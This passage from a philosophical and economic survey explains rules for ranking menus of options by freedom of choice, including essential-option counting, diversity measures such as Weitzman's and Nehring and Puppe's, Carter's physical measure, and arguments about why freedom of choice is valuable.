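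Nehring and Puppe prove that a ranking fits a family with this property if and only if removing all the inessential options at once still makes no difference. This condition can fail when a driver has two identical red cars to choose from. Neither car is essential while the other is available, but the driver loses something if both are removed.

### Comparing menus by their essential options

Essential options settle comparisons between a menu and its parts. To compare menus that do not contain each other, Puppe and Xu (2010), in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, propose the rule that Costella tested on Bob, which counts the essential options that each menu contributes to the pool:

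A ≽ B if and only if |E(A ∪ B) ∩ A| ≥ |E(A ∪ B) ∩ B|,

where E(A ∪ B) is the set of essential options in the pool. They derive the rule from contraction consistency, the requirement that every menu has at least one essential option, and four further axioms:

- Dominance: if none of the options essential in the pool are on B, then A ≻ B.
- Symmetry: if two menus play exactly the same part in determining which options are essential, they tie.
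- Expansion dominance: if A ≽ B, and every option in the pool is essential even after a new option joins it, then adding the new option to A makes A strictly better than B.
- Composition: adding options that are inessential in the pool to either menu does not change the ranking.

To prove this, suppose A and B each hold t of the options essential in the pool. By contraction consistency, these options all remain essential in any menu made up only of them, so A's t options tie with B's by symmetry. The rest of each menu makes no difference by composition, so A ~ B. If A holds more of the essential options than B, adding A's extra ones one at a time to such a tie puts A ahead by expansion dominance. If B holds none, A is ahead by dominance.

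The rule reduces to counting if every option is essential in every menu, and to the indirect-utility rule if every menu has exactly one essential option. Symmetry also keeps the sensible part of the no-choice axiom. Two single-option menus are ranked equally if both options are essential in the combined menu, so {train} ~ {red car}, but {train} ≻ {hopping}. If the reader and the driver define which options are essential, the rule gives M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ≻ M4.

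Romero-Medina attributes this way of counting to Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 article, but Puppe and Xu state that their own rule differs from both rules in that article. In their example, four reasonable people rank five options, and the two menus are A = {x, y, z} and B = {a, b}.

| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, a, b, y, z |
| 2 | x, y, z, b, a |
| 3 | a, z, y, b, x |
| 4 | b, y, x, z, a |

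These people would choose x, x, a and b from the pool, so B has two essential options, A has only one, and B ≻ A. The challengers rule compares each option only with those in the other menu. Person 1 prefers x to both a and b, and person 2 prefers both y and z to a and b, so all three of A's options count. Both of B's options also count, because of persons 3 and 4. The rule therefore ranks A above B, by three options to two.

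### A cycle with six options

The Puppe and Xu rule satisfies both of Jones and Sugden's principles, but it is not always transitive. With just the reader and the driver, the train ties with both the blue car and the red car, because in each pair the reader prefers one option and the driver the other. But the red car ranks above the blue car, since both people prefer it.

Puppe and Xu also give an example with six options in which strict rankings form a cycle. The options can be ways of getting home. Suppose every reasonable person prefers the express train to the tram, the bus and the coach, and any ordering that respects this is reasonable, wherever it places the car and the bicycle.

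1. {tram, bus, coach} ≻ {car, bicycle}, because all five options are essential in the pool, so the score is three to two.
2. {car, bicycle} ≻ {express train}, because all three are essential, so the score is two to one.
3. {express train} ≻ {tram, bus, coach}, because only the express is essential, so the score is one to nil.

A person offered all three menus cannot take one without passing up another that ranks above it. The challengers rule produces the same cycle. Each of the three transitive counting rules breaks it at a different point:

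| Rule | Order of the three menus |
|---|---|
| Favourites rule | {tram, bus, coach} ≻ {car, bicycle} ≻ {express train} |
| Romero-Medina's rule | {car, bicycle} ≻ {express train} ≻ {tram, bus, coach} |
| Foster's count of covered options | {express train} ≻ {tram, bus, coach} ≻ {car, bicycle} |

The favourites rule conflicts with the third comparison, since it ranks the best public transport last. Romero-Medina's rule conflicts with the first, because nobody would choose the tram, bus or coach if the express were available. Foster's count conflicts with the second, because the express covers four options and the other menus cover three and two. The favourites rule's order is the hardest to accept, because it implies that a person is less free for having the one form of public transport everybody prefers.

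Puppe and Xu proved that their rule is transitive only if a single ordering, possibly with ties, determines which options are essential. Under such an ordering, if two options are both essential in a menu, then in any larger menu they must either both be essential or both be inessential. The six-option example violates this condition, because the tram and the car are both essential in {tram, car}, but adding the express makes only the tram inessential. Puppe and Xu call the result "slightly discouraging", because the reason for consulting several preferences was to avoid relying on one.

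However, the single ordering need not be anyone's actual preference. For example, if all orderings without ties are reasonable, every option is essential in every menu. The single ordering that gives this result ranks all options as equally good, even if the chooser strongly prefers some to others.

In another of their examples, a person can say only whether each option is at least as good as some status quo. Options that meet this standard are essential on every menu that contains them, and the others are essential only on menus where no option meets it. If the train and both cars meet the standard and hopping does not, the rule is transitive and agrees with all three of Sen's verdicts. It needs only one judgment about each option, which makes it more practical than most of its rivals. But it gives M1 ~ M2, because two cars of different colours count as much as a car and a train. Puppe and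 Xu trace this failure to the composition axiom, which prevents their rule from accounting for how similar the options are.

### Who counts as reasonable

The reasonable people considered so far are a reader and a driver, but it is not clear who should decide which people count as reasonable. Suppose someone adds a third person, who also likes driving but prefers the blue car to the red one.

| Rule | Reader and driver | With the person who prefers blue |
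|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | M1 ≻ M2, and M2 and M3 unranked | M2 unranked against both M1 and M3 |
| Covered options | M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 | M1 ~ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 |
| Favourites | M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ~ M4 | M1 ~ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4 |
| Challengers, Romero-Medina, Puppe and Xu | M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ≻ M4 | M1 ~ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 |

M1 is no longer better than M2 under any of these rules. A taste for blue cars is surely reasonable in the sense that nothing is wrong with it, but counting it brings back the problem the reference set was supposed to solve. Romero-Medina says at one point that a reasonable person may have any preference that is not contradictory or illogical. Taken literally, this includes a person who likes hopping best. All the counting rules in the table then reduce to the cardinality rule, which the appeal to reasonable people was meant to avoid.

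In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden takes the view, which he associates with Hume, that desires are not open to rational appraisal. He also thinks that people often lack stable or consistent preferences. He therefore proposes measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, not only the preferences they have. The proposal fits the original motive for looking beyond the chooser's own preferences, but it makes it harder to say why the taste for hopping should not count. Sugden's 2003 article is titled *Opportunity as a space for individuality: its value and the impossibility of measuring it*.

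Costella divides the stricter definitions into substantive and procedural ones. A substantive definition sets a standard for the preferences themselves. The standard may be an objective account of what is reasonable, or it may be the preferences that the person could come to have, those of their social group, or those that a large enough share of society holds. Costella reports that van Hees and Wissenburg, Bavetta and Guala, Bavetta and Peragine, and Binder have all found such definitions problematic, because it is hard to find one that people agree on. Relying on what most people want avoids the philosophical dispute, but it makes one person's freedom depend on other people's tastes. If nearly everyone in a town came to despise cycling, then by this standard a ban on bicycles would not reduce the freedom of the one resident who loves it.

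Binder (2019) replaced the reasonable-person standard with a procedure that starts from a person's identities or deeper values and ranks one option above another only if none of these values places it lower. The reasonable preferences are all the complete and transitive orderings that extend this partial ranking.

Suppose again that Costella's Bob rates medicine higher for helping people, farming higher for working outdoors, and mining last on both. He could then reasonably put medicine first, put farming first, or rank the two equally. Under the Puppe and Xu rule, {doctor, farmer} therefore has two essential options and {farmer, miner} has one, whether Bob currently prefers medicine or farming.

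Costella objects that Binder's definition requires a lot of information. People must know their deeper values and how each value ranks the options, and many people may not know this. An outside observer would also find these rankings difficult to elicit. The objection is fair, although Costella's own conditions also require some of this information.

Binder's procedure also changes whose opinion counts. Suppose Bob rated farming above medicine on both concerns. No reasonable preference, in Binder's sense, would put medicine first, so closing the medical schools would not reduce his freedom. Under Jones and Sugden's test, the closure would reduce his freedom if some reasonable person in Bob's position might want to be a doctor.

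## How different the options are from one another

Every counting rule that relies on reasonable preferences ranks M2 equal to M1 if even one person likes blue cars. Yet most people would say that a red car and a blue car give less choice than a red car and a train, whoever is choosing. The two cars are nearly the same, and a rule could take account of this directly, without considering anyone's preferences.

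A rule that accounts for how different the options are must give up strong independence. Under that condition, if {red car} and {train} tie, they still tie after adding a blue car to both, even though only the person with the train gains a new way of travelling. Pattanaik and Xu gave a version of this example when they derived the cardinality rule, and suggested dropping strong independence because of it.

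Sen responded to counting options by bringing in preferences. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, instead looks at how much the options differ. He thinks preferences matter to the value of freedom but are not needed to say how much freedom a person has.

### The options furthest apart

In 1993 the economist Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert proposed that a menu offers more freedom the larger its range. Each option is a point in a space with one dimension for each measurable characteristic. The menu's range is the convex hull of these points, which consists of the points and everything that lies between them. Two points span a line segment, and three usually span a triangle.

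If the characteristics are journey time and cost, the train and the red car lie at different points, so M1 spans a segment. The two cars lie at the same point, so M2 has no more extent than a single option, and M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ~ M4. But {train, hopping} spans a much longer segment than M1 because hopping takes so long, and ranking sets by range therefore favours extreme options, even terrible ones.

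Van Hees objects with an example about free speech. Suppose opinions lie on a scale from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right. One country allows only the opinions 0 and 10, and another allows every opinion on the scale. They have the same range, so they count as equally free. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express. But van Hees points out that many Western countries allow everything except the far right. If such a country allows all opinions from 0 to 9, it has less range than the country that allows only 0 and 10, and so counts as having less freedom of speech, which is hard to accept.

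*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) ranks menus by their two most dissimilar options. This requires comparing pairs but not measuring how much they differ. For example, one might judge that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon. The most dissimilar pair in M1 is the train and the red car, and in M2 it is the two cars. M3 and M4 have no pair, so M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4.

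They derive this rule from three axioms. Two-option menus rank higher the more dissimilar their options are, and a menu ranks at least as high as any menu it contains. The third axiom concerns a menu A and three groups of options. If A is at least as diverse as every pair of the groups combined, it must be at least as diverse as all three combined.

The third axiom is the doubtful one. Suppose the train differs from hopping by 7, from the bus by 5 and from the tram by 3, and the bus differs from the tram by 3. Then {train, hopping} is more diverse than any pair drawn from the train, the bus and the tram, so by the axiom it must be at least as diverse as all three together. Someone who thinks several moderate differences can outweigh one large one will disagree. Bervoets and Gravel concede that it is counterintuitive for walking and the train to offer as much diversity as walking, the train,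 a bicycle and a car. One could break ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pairs, and so on, but walking and the train would still rank as more diverse than the train, the bicycle and the car.

Bervoets and Gravel also combine their rule with reasonable preferences, comparing only the options on each menu that some reasonable person would choose from it. With the reader and the driver, adding hopping to the train then doesn't raise the menu's rank, as Sen wanted. But, as under the favourites rule, adding an option that everybody prefers can lower a menu's rank, which Bervoets and Gravel think limits the rule's usefulness.

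### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, still rank menus by counting, but they count groups of similar options instead of individual options. They treat any two options as either similar or not, and divide each menu into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another. The menu with more groups ranks higher. The two cars form one group, so M1 scores 2 and the other three menus score 1.

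Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, explain the three axioms behind this rule. One is the no-choice axiom. Another says that when all the options on a menu are similar, a new option improves the menu if it differs from at least one of them, and otherwise makes no difference. The last replaces strong independence. If A ranks at least as high as B, and a group of similar options C ranks at least as high as another such group D, then A with C added ranks at least as high as B with D added, provided that C brings A a new group. The proviso prevents a second car from counting as a gain for someone who already has one. (Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, obtained the same rule from a different set of axioms.)

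Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. A minibus may resemble both a car and a bus, although a car does not resemble a bus. If all the vehicles in a group must be similar to one another, these three need at least two groups, and the minibus can go in either. Ten vehicles in order of size, each similar only to its neighbours, need at least five groups.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats options as either similar or dissimilar, with no degrees in between. Van Hees notes that if a blue train is dissimilar to both a red bus and a glass of red wine, the rule ranks the menus {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} as offering equal freedom. If all the options are dissimilar to one another, the rule ranks menus by the number of options they contain.

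### Trying to repair independence

Van Hees tried to keep Pattanaik and Xu's framework while allowing for degrees of difference. He replaced strong independence with a weaker axiom, restricted independence:

- If A ~ B, adding x to both puts ahead the menu that x is further from. If x is equally far from both, they still tie.
- If A ≻ B, and x is at least as far from A as from B, then A is still ahead after x joins both.

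This axiom requires a distance between an option and a whole menu. The obvious candidate is the distance to the nearest option on the menu. Van Hees proved that with this distance no ranking can satisfy both restricted independence and the no-choice axiom if there are four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. Write 1, 2, 3 and 4 for these holidays:

1. {1} ~ {4} by the no-choice axiom. Holiday 3 is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
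2. Holiday 2 is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
3. Start again from {1} ~ {4}, and add holiday 2 first. It is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
4. Holiday 3 is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts line 2.

The proof does not assume that the ranking is transitive. The problem arises in lines 2 and 4. Holiday 2 lies between 1 and 3 and resembles both, whereas only one option in {3, 4} is close to it. The distance to the nearest option is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference. Van Hees derived similar contradictions for the distance to the furthest option and, with a stronger axiom and five evenly spaced options, for a weighted average of the nearest and furthest distances.

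Adding up a new option's distances from all the options on a menu avoids these contradictions but has an absurd consequence. Suppose a person can take a holiday of 7 days or 21 days. A 14-day holiday differs from each by 7 days, for a total of 14. A 6-day holiday differs from one by 1 day and from the other by 15, for a total of 16. The 6-day holiday therefore adds more to the menu, although it is almost the same as the 7-day one. Van Hees proposed that an option nearly identical to one already on the menu should never add more than an option well away from all of them. He showed that this requirement conflicts with measuring an option's contribution by its total or average distance from the options on the menu.

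These results show that van Hees's repairs of strong independence fail for all the distances he tried. He takes this as support for two approaches that weaken independence further or do without it. He still assumes that diversity is relevant to freedom, and the results do not show otherwise.

### Weitzman's recursive measure

The economist Martin Weitzman developed one of these approaches in 1992, with biological species in mind. As Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001), in *The Measurement of Diversity*, state his measure, a single option has diversity 0, and the diversity of a larger menu A is

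V(A) = max [V(A − {a}) + d(a, A − {a})],

where a ranges over the options in A and d(a, A − {a}) is the distance from a to the nearest of the others. Bossert and colleagues proved that there is a simpler way to calculate it. Find the option with the nearest neighbour, using the next-nearest neighbour to break ties. Write down the distance to the nearest neighbour, remove the option, and repeat until one option is left. The sum of the distances is V(A).

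Suppose the two cars are 1 apart and different modes of travel are 6 apart. Then M1 scores 6, M2 scores 1, and M3 and M4 score 0. The set of all four options scores 13: removing one of the cars adds 1, and then removing two of the three remaining options adds 6 each.

Bossert and colleagues avoid van Hees's contradiction with a narrower independence axiom. It applies only if the added option is equally far from both menus and the procedure would remove it first from each. The procedure removes holiday 2 first from {1, 2, 3} but holiday 3 first from {2, 3, 4}, so line 2 of the proof no longer follows. Both menus score 3.

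Under this measure, adding holiday 2 to {3} raises the score from 0 to 1, but adding it to {3, 4} raises the score from 1 to 3. The same holiday adds more to the larger menu, although that menu contains everything in the smaller one. Nehring and Puppe call this counterintuitive in *Diversity*, and it is, since a person with more options should have less to gain from another similar one.

The problem disappears if the distances form a hierarchy, meaning that among any three options the two largest distances are equal. Each new option then adds its distance from the nearest option already on the menu, and the total is the same whatever order the options are added in. The two cars and the train meet this condition, with distances of 1, 6 and 6, but evenly spaced holidays do not.

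### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe start from the options' attributes and derive the distances between options from them. Each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a menu is the total weight of its options' attributes, counting each attribute once. Suppose each option has a unique attribute with weight 1, and the three modes of travel (rail, car and foot) have weight 5 each. A menu of two trains then has a diversity of 7, and a menu of one train and one car has a diversity of 12.

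| Menu | Options' own attributes | Modes of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = {train, red car} | 1 + 1 | 5 + 5 | 12 |
| M2 = {red car, blue car} | 1 + 1 | 5 | 7 |
| M3 = {train} | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| M4 = {hopping} | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A blue car adds 6 to {train}, because it brings its own attribute and a new mode, but only 1 to {red car}. Strong independence ruled out this judgement. An option can never add more to a larger menu than to a smaller one inside it, so the odd feature of Weitzman's measure cannot arise. In this example the totals are Weitzman's scores plus 6, because the attributes form a hierarchy. The measure would be the cardinality rule if the modes had no weight, and it would count groups of similar options if only the modes had weight.

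Attributes can also register differences that distances between pairs miss. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example, which fits a choice of jobs. Describe each job by whether it is outdoors, abroad, in a team or at night, and compare two menus:

| | Menu J | Menu K |
|---|---|---|
| First job | None of the four | None of the four |
| Second job | Team, night | Team, night |
| Third job | Outdoors, team | Outdoors, team |
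| Fourth job | Abroad, team | Outdoors, night |

Any two jobs on the same menu differ in exactly two features. If all features matter equally, any measure that uses only the distances between pairs of jobs ranks menus J and K equally. But J lets the person choose either way on each of the four features, while K has no job abroad. Nehring and Puppe's measure ranks J higher when its attributes include the combinations of features.

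Nehring and Puppe's approach requires a lot of information. Any group of options might share an attribute, so there are 15 possible attributes for four options and 1,023 for ten. They reduce the number by admitting only attributes that fit a pattern. For holidays of different lengths, the pattern could allow "between two and four weeks" but not "an odd number of weeks".

All these measures place M1 first, and all tie M3 with M4. With the weights in the table, {train, hopping} also scores 12, the same as M1. The measures are consistent with only one of Sen's three verdicts, that the red car adds something to the train. This is reasonable if the measures concern diversity alone. Bossert and colleagues say they do not intend a diversity ranking to measure how desirable a menu is. Anyone who uses such a ranking to measure the value of a person's freedom needs another way to account for hopping.

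### Who decides what is similar

Bossert and colleagues suggest in their 2002 paper that similarity is a matter of "objective judgment or social norms" rather than individual opinion. To decide whether two political parties are similar, for example, one can compare their policies on important issues, such as tax, education and defence. But somebody has to decide which issues are important, because any two parties differ in countless ways, including trivial ones such as the colour of their posters.

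The same problem arises with the cars. Suppose the train is red, each colour has a weight of 5, each mode of travel has a weight of 1, and each option's own attribute keeps its weight of 1. M1 now scores 9, since it has two modes but only one colour, and M2 scores 13, since it has one mode and two colours. The order has reversed although the vehicles are the same. We can object to these weights because colour hardly matters when someone wants to get home, but that objection is a claim about what people want from a journey.

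Nehring and Puppe show that the weights can be derived from a person's preferences over lotteries over sets of options, provided that the person prefers one lottery to another whenever it makes every attribute more likely to be present. The weights then express how much that person values each attribute. Nehring and Puppe also allow the weights to be read as measuring only diversity, though they cite Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that even measuring diversity presupposes a value judgement.

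So diversity brings preferences back in, but only in part. Someone who loves trains and someone who hates them can agree that a train differs more from a car than one car does from another. They need to agree on which features of a journey matter, but not on which journey is best. Such agreement is easier to reach than agreement on a reference set of preferences, but it is not guaranteed. In Nehring and Puppe's example, a whale is like a rhinoceros because both are mammals, and like a shark because both live in the ocean. Which it resembles more depends on the weights given to these attributes.

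### One option or a thousand

The number of options depends on how finely we describe them, as the train's two departure times showed. A commuter with a car could be said to have one option, "drive", or a thousand, one for each route home.

Measures of diversity only partly solve this problem. If each route has its own attribute with weight 1, the commuter's menu scores 1,005 under the attribute measure, against 12 for M1. If the routes are all similar, grouping and the most-dissimilar-pair measure both still rank M1 higher, but they do so by ignoring small differences. Dividing the car's weight of 1 among its thousand routes keeps the menu's score at 6 however finely someone describes it, but this presupposes that the thousand routes together amount to one option.

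The philosopher Ian Carter wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's view of which differences between options matter. He thinks freedom is valuable whatever a person is free to do, so the measure also has to ignore the value of the options. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he proposed measuring the extent of the physical actions open to a person. A particular action happens at a particular place and time, and describing it differently does not create another action. "Driving home" and "driving home by the ring road," for example, may describe the same action.

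Particular actions can still be divided indefinitely, since a car can leave a second later or a centimetre further to the left. Carter's solution is to divide space and time into small units of equal size and use the same units for everyone. This is like measuring the area of a lake by laying a grid over a map. Smaller squares give a larger count for every lake, but the ratio between two lakes approaches a fixed value as the squares shrink. The thousand routes then count for as much as the streets and times they cover, and naming each route adds nothing.

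Carter denies that diversity in itself makes a person freer, as van Hees notes. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, adds that economists often confuse freedom with freedom of choice. Someone who can only take the train is free to take it but has no choice. A person can also gain more of either without gaining more of the other, so the blue car could add to the driver's freedom while adding almost nothing to their freedom of choice.

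The philosopher Charles Taylor had already attacked purely quantitative measures of freedom in 1979, by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it had few traffic lights. Far more people stop at a red light in London each day than would go to church in Tirana if they were allowed to, so a count of the acts prevented could make Albania the freer country. A defender of Carter's measure can reply that Taylor compares only two restrictions, and that Albania also stopped its citizens from travelling abroad, holding meetings and much else. Counting these restrictions too probably ranks Britain as freer, as it should. But the ban on religion still counts only for the movements it prevented, and most people would say that it mattered for another reason.

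Physical size is also a poor guide in small cases. Marking a ballot for one candidate takes almost the same movement as marking it for another, so taking a candidate off the ballot removes hardly any physical freedom. In the example of the four menus, the person hopping home can turn off the road, stop or go back at any moment, while the train passenger has to stay on board between stations. Carter's measure could therefore rank M4 above M3, depending on how much weight it gives to the passenger's speed and distance.

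## Whether freedom of choice is valuable in itself

Carter's measure may rank a person hopping home above a person on the train because it ignores what the freedom is for. Such a measure is worth having only if the amount of freedom matters regardless of what a person can do with it. Philosophers and economists have given several reasons for valuing freedom of choice, which support different ways of ranking menus. A writer can accept more than one of these reasons. Jones and Marciano (2026) point out that Hayek, the economist James Buchanan and Sen each treated freedom both as an end and as a means.

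### Freedom as a means

The simplest argument is that freedom gets people what they want:

1. It is good for people to get what they prefer.
2. People who pick for themselves usually pick what they prefer.
3. So a menu is valuable to the extent that it lets the person have something they prefer.

This argument supports the indirect-utility rule if the person's preferences are fixed and known, and rules like Arrow's if the person is unsure what they will want. Neither version gives any value to choosing itself. Under either version, a commuter would lose nothing if a friend knew their mood perfectly and booked the right journey every evening.

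John Stuart Mill gave two further arguments in *On Liberty* (1859). The first is that freedom produces a variety of ways of living, which he called "experiments of living". Nobody knows in advance which of them are good, and everybody can learn from the results. A commuter who would never have thought of cycling may take it up after seeing colleagues who cycle arrive early and cheerful. People therefore benefit from options they do not take, as long as somebody else takes them. A ranking of one person's menus leaves out this benefit, because the benefit depends on what the whole population does.

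Mill's second argument concerns the chooser:

1. It is good for people to have developed powers of judgment.
2. These powers, like muscles, develop only with use.
3. People use them when they make a choice, and do not use them when they merely follow custom.
4. So it is good for people to have choices to make.

A menu with one obviously best option gives hardly any practice in judging, so {train, hopping} is no better in this respect than {train}. The favourites rule fits best, even though it implies that opening an excellent express line makes a traveller less free. The traveller does get less practice in judging, since they no longer have to think. But almost anyone would accept that loss for a better train, and they can practise on other decisions.

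### Choosing as part of a good life

The benefits Mill describes come from choosing, but a person might conceivably get them in some other way. Other writers think choosing is itself part of what makes a life good.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks what characteristics of people make it wrong to use them for others' benefit without their consent. He conjectures that the answer has to do with the meaning of life. People give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and they cannot do so if others settle everything for them. If a meaningful life is valuable, so is the freedom it requires.

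The argument that choice lets people shape their lives applies to careers, marriages and religions, but hardly to the choice between the train and the car. Nozick also uses the idea to explain why people must not interfere with one another, which is different from saying that they should have more options. If a landslide cuts off a village, the villagers have fewer lives to choose from, but on Nozick's view nobody has wronged them.

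Thomas Hurka's argument in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) applies to small choices too. He values agency, meaning making things happen by one's own decision. Someone who picks one career out of ten decides both that they follow that career and that they do not follow the other nine, while someone with only one possible career decides only the first. With n options a person rejects n − 1, so the argument leads to counting options. It therefore has the same problem with the red and blue cars, because turning down the blue car counts for as much as turning down the train. Unlike the cardinality rule, it must also leave out options the person does not know about, since nobody can reject an option they never knew they had.

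Sen's argument starts from a comparison between fasting and starving:

1. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little and be equally undernourished.
2. Fasting means not eating when one could have eaten.
3. So the two people are doing different things, although the only difference between them is that one had food on the menu.
4. If how well a life goes depends partly on what the person does, it depends partly on the menu.

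Taking away a fasting person's food turns the fast into starvation, even though the person was not going to eat. The indirect-utility rule, which ranks a set of options by its best option, seems to treat this as no loss.

An economist can reply that the options need a fuller description. If the person's best option is "fasting" and not merely "eating nothing", then removing the food also removes the best option, and the rule ranks the smaller menu lower. But nobody can face the menu {fasting}, because a person with a single option cannot fast. Nearly every axiom about menus, including Kreps's condition, involves adding or removing one option while the others stay the same, so those axioms no longer apply if removing the food changes what the remaining option is. The alternative is to keep the simple descriptions and rank pairs consisting of a menu and the option chosen from it, as Gravel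 did.

Sen's example of fasting shows that an unchosen option can matter, but not that every unchosen option does. The option of one decent meal is enough for going without food to count as fasting, and having fifty dishes to choose from would not make it more of a fast. It is also doubtful whether taking the train when one could have driven is a different activity from simply taking the train.

Pietro Intropi gives a reason for keeping even bad options open. He considers an account of well-being on which something improves a person's life only if it is good and the person endorses it, and combines it with Serena Olsaretti's empirical claim that people are unlikely to endorse a good that someone forces on them. It follows that there is usually a reason to leave people free to forgo what is good for them. On this argument, an employer who makes everyone take the train should let them hop instead,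 so that those who take the train do so willingly. This conflicts with Sen's verdict that the option of hopping adds nothing. However, the argument applies only when someone does the forcing, because a commuter who takes the train for lack of a road may readily endorse it.

### Freedom as such

Carter thinks that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that it is valuable as freedom and not only as the freedom to do this or that. Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, separates being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom. Interviewed by Costella for *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he explains how he gets from this distinction to a way of measuring:

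1. Liberals say that people should have more freedom, or equal freedom, or as much as possible.
2. Such claims make sense only if it matters how much freedom people have.
3. If the amount matters, the value of a person's freedom cannot be just the sum of the values of the particular things they can do.
4. So a measure of the amount must leave out how valuable those things are.

Carter compares freedom with money, which people want both for the purchases they have in mind and for whatever they come to want later. Hayek had similarly argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that nobody can foresee which freedoms will turn out to be useful, or to whom. This value is still instrumental, but nobody can divide it among particular freedoms in advance. Carter's idea resembles the preference for flexibility, except that it does not rely on a list of possible tastes with probabilities attached.

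Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, reconstructs a different argument for the same conclusion. Vasilij and Rose are convinced Communists in the 1970s, he in Moscow and she in New York. Both are happy and neither feels coerced. Suppose being a Communist is the only valuable option for either of them, and Rose has nine other options while Vasilij has none. Many people would say Rose's life is better. Since both get the same valuable thing, the difference must come from Rose's greater freedom, so freedom adds value beyond that of the options themselves.

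The example is less decisive than it looks. A reader may think Rose better off because Vasilij would be in danger if he changed his mind, but that reason appeals to the value of flexibility. To exclude it, we have to imagine that he will certainly never change his mind, and then it is harder to feel sure that Rose's life is better.

### Kinds of value and the rules that fit them

These arguments appeal to different kinds of value:

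- Freedom has intrinsic value if a commuter who will certainly take the train every day still loses something when the car in the garage goes, although having it had no effect on their character, their safety or anything else.
- Constitutive value is the value something has as a part of something else that is valuable. The option to eat is part of what makes a fast a fast.
- Non-specific value is the value something has whatever particular form it takes. A hundred pounds has value even for a person with nothing in mind to buy.

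Something can have non-specific value as well as instrumental or intrinsic value. Money has non-specific value although it is only a means, and if freedom is intrinsically valuable as freedom, it also has non-specific value.

It is hard to tell from people's judgments about menus which of these kinds of value they attach to freedom. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues 2023) treats a person as attaching intrinsic value to freedom if they judge that menu A offers more freedom than menu B, that the best option on B is at least as good as the best on A, and that A is nevertheless better overall. This test rules out the simplest instrumental reason for preferring A. But Mill's student of judgment, Sen's faster and Carter's saver could all make the same judgments without thinking that freedom is valuable in itself.

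The table shows which rule suits each argument and whether, under that rule, the red car or hopping adds anything to a menu that already has the train. It assumes the person is sure they prefer the train.

| Reason for valuing freedom | Kind of value | Rule that fits | Red car adds? | Hopping adds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what one prefers | Instrumental | Indirect utility | No | No |
| Practice in judging (Mill) | Instrumental | Favourites rule | Yes | No |
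| Shaping one's life (Nozick) | Constitutive | Compare only options that matter to a plan of life | No | No |
| Having options to reject (Hurka) | Constitutive | Counting | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing as part of the outcome (Sen) | Constitutive | Best option, with credit for others worth having | Yes | No |
| Freedom as such (Carter) | Non-specific | Extent of physical action | Yes | Yes |

Someone who thinks freedom of choice is valuable in itself still needs a rule for ranking menus. They have to say what makes one menu freer than another, and could count options, compare their diversity or ask what reasonable people would choose. They must also decide how to weigh freedom against the quality of the best option, which requires one of the rules that combine the two.

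Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He sets out five conditions, each of which he thinks is plausible if freedom of choice has such value, and gives a counterexample to show that they cannot all be true. The conflict between the no-choice axiom and Jones and Sugden's two principles works in a similar way. Someone who believes in intrinsic value can respond by rejecting one of the conditions, as Sen rejects the no-choice axiom. The argument is therefore only as strong as its least plausible condition, but the believer must still say which condition is false.

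### Why more options need not be better

A person can value freedom for itself without wanting every menu to be as large as possible. The value may lie in having a choice at all, and two good options are enough for that. Or each new option may add less value than the one before, while its drawbacks stay the same.

Suppose the freedom in a menu of n equally good options is worth 2 − 2/n, and each option after the first reduces the menu's value by 0.2 because of the time and trouble it takes.

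| Options | Value of the freedom | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each added option makes the person freer, and freedom is always good in itself, but the fourth option leaves the person worse off overall. The intrinsic value of freedom implies only that more freedom is better if nothing else changes, and adding an option usually changes something else.

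Gerald Dworkin listed several such changes in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). Deciding takes time, effort and information. Having a choice also makes people responsible for the result. Before prenatal tests existed, nobody could blame parents for the birth of a child with an inherited disease, but parents who now decline a test may have to justify themselves. Other people can also pressure someone to use an option. In a class discussion of Dworkin's article at Pomona College, a student suggested that a liberal college policy on drinking exposes students to unwanted pressure to conform. A ban would give students an excuse for refusing a drink.

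The obvious reply is that people can be allowed not to choose. A diner can ask the waiter to decide, and the larger menu then takes no effort. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that governments and companies are being paternalistic when they insist on a choice from people who would rather not make one. He favours asking people to choose while letting them opt out and accept a default. This deals well with the effort of deciding but does much less about responsibility and pressure, because a parent who leaves the decision about a test to a doctor could have made it instead, and other people know that.

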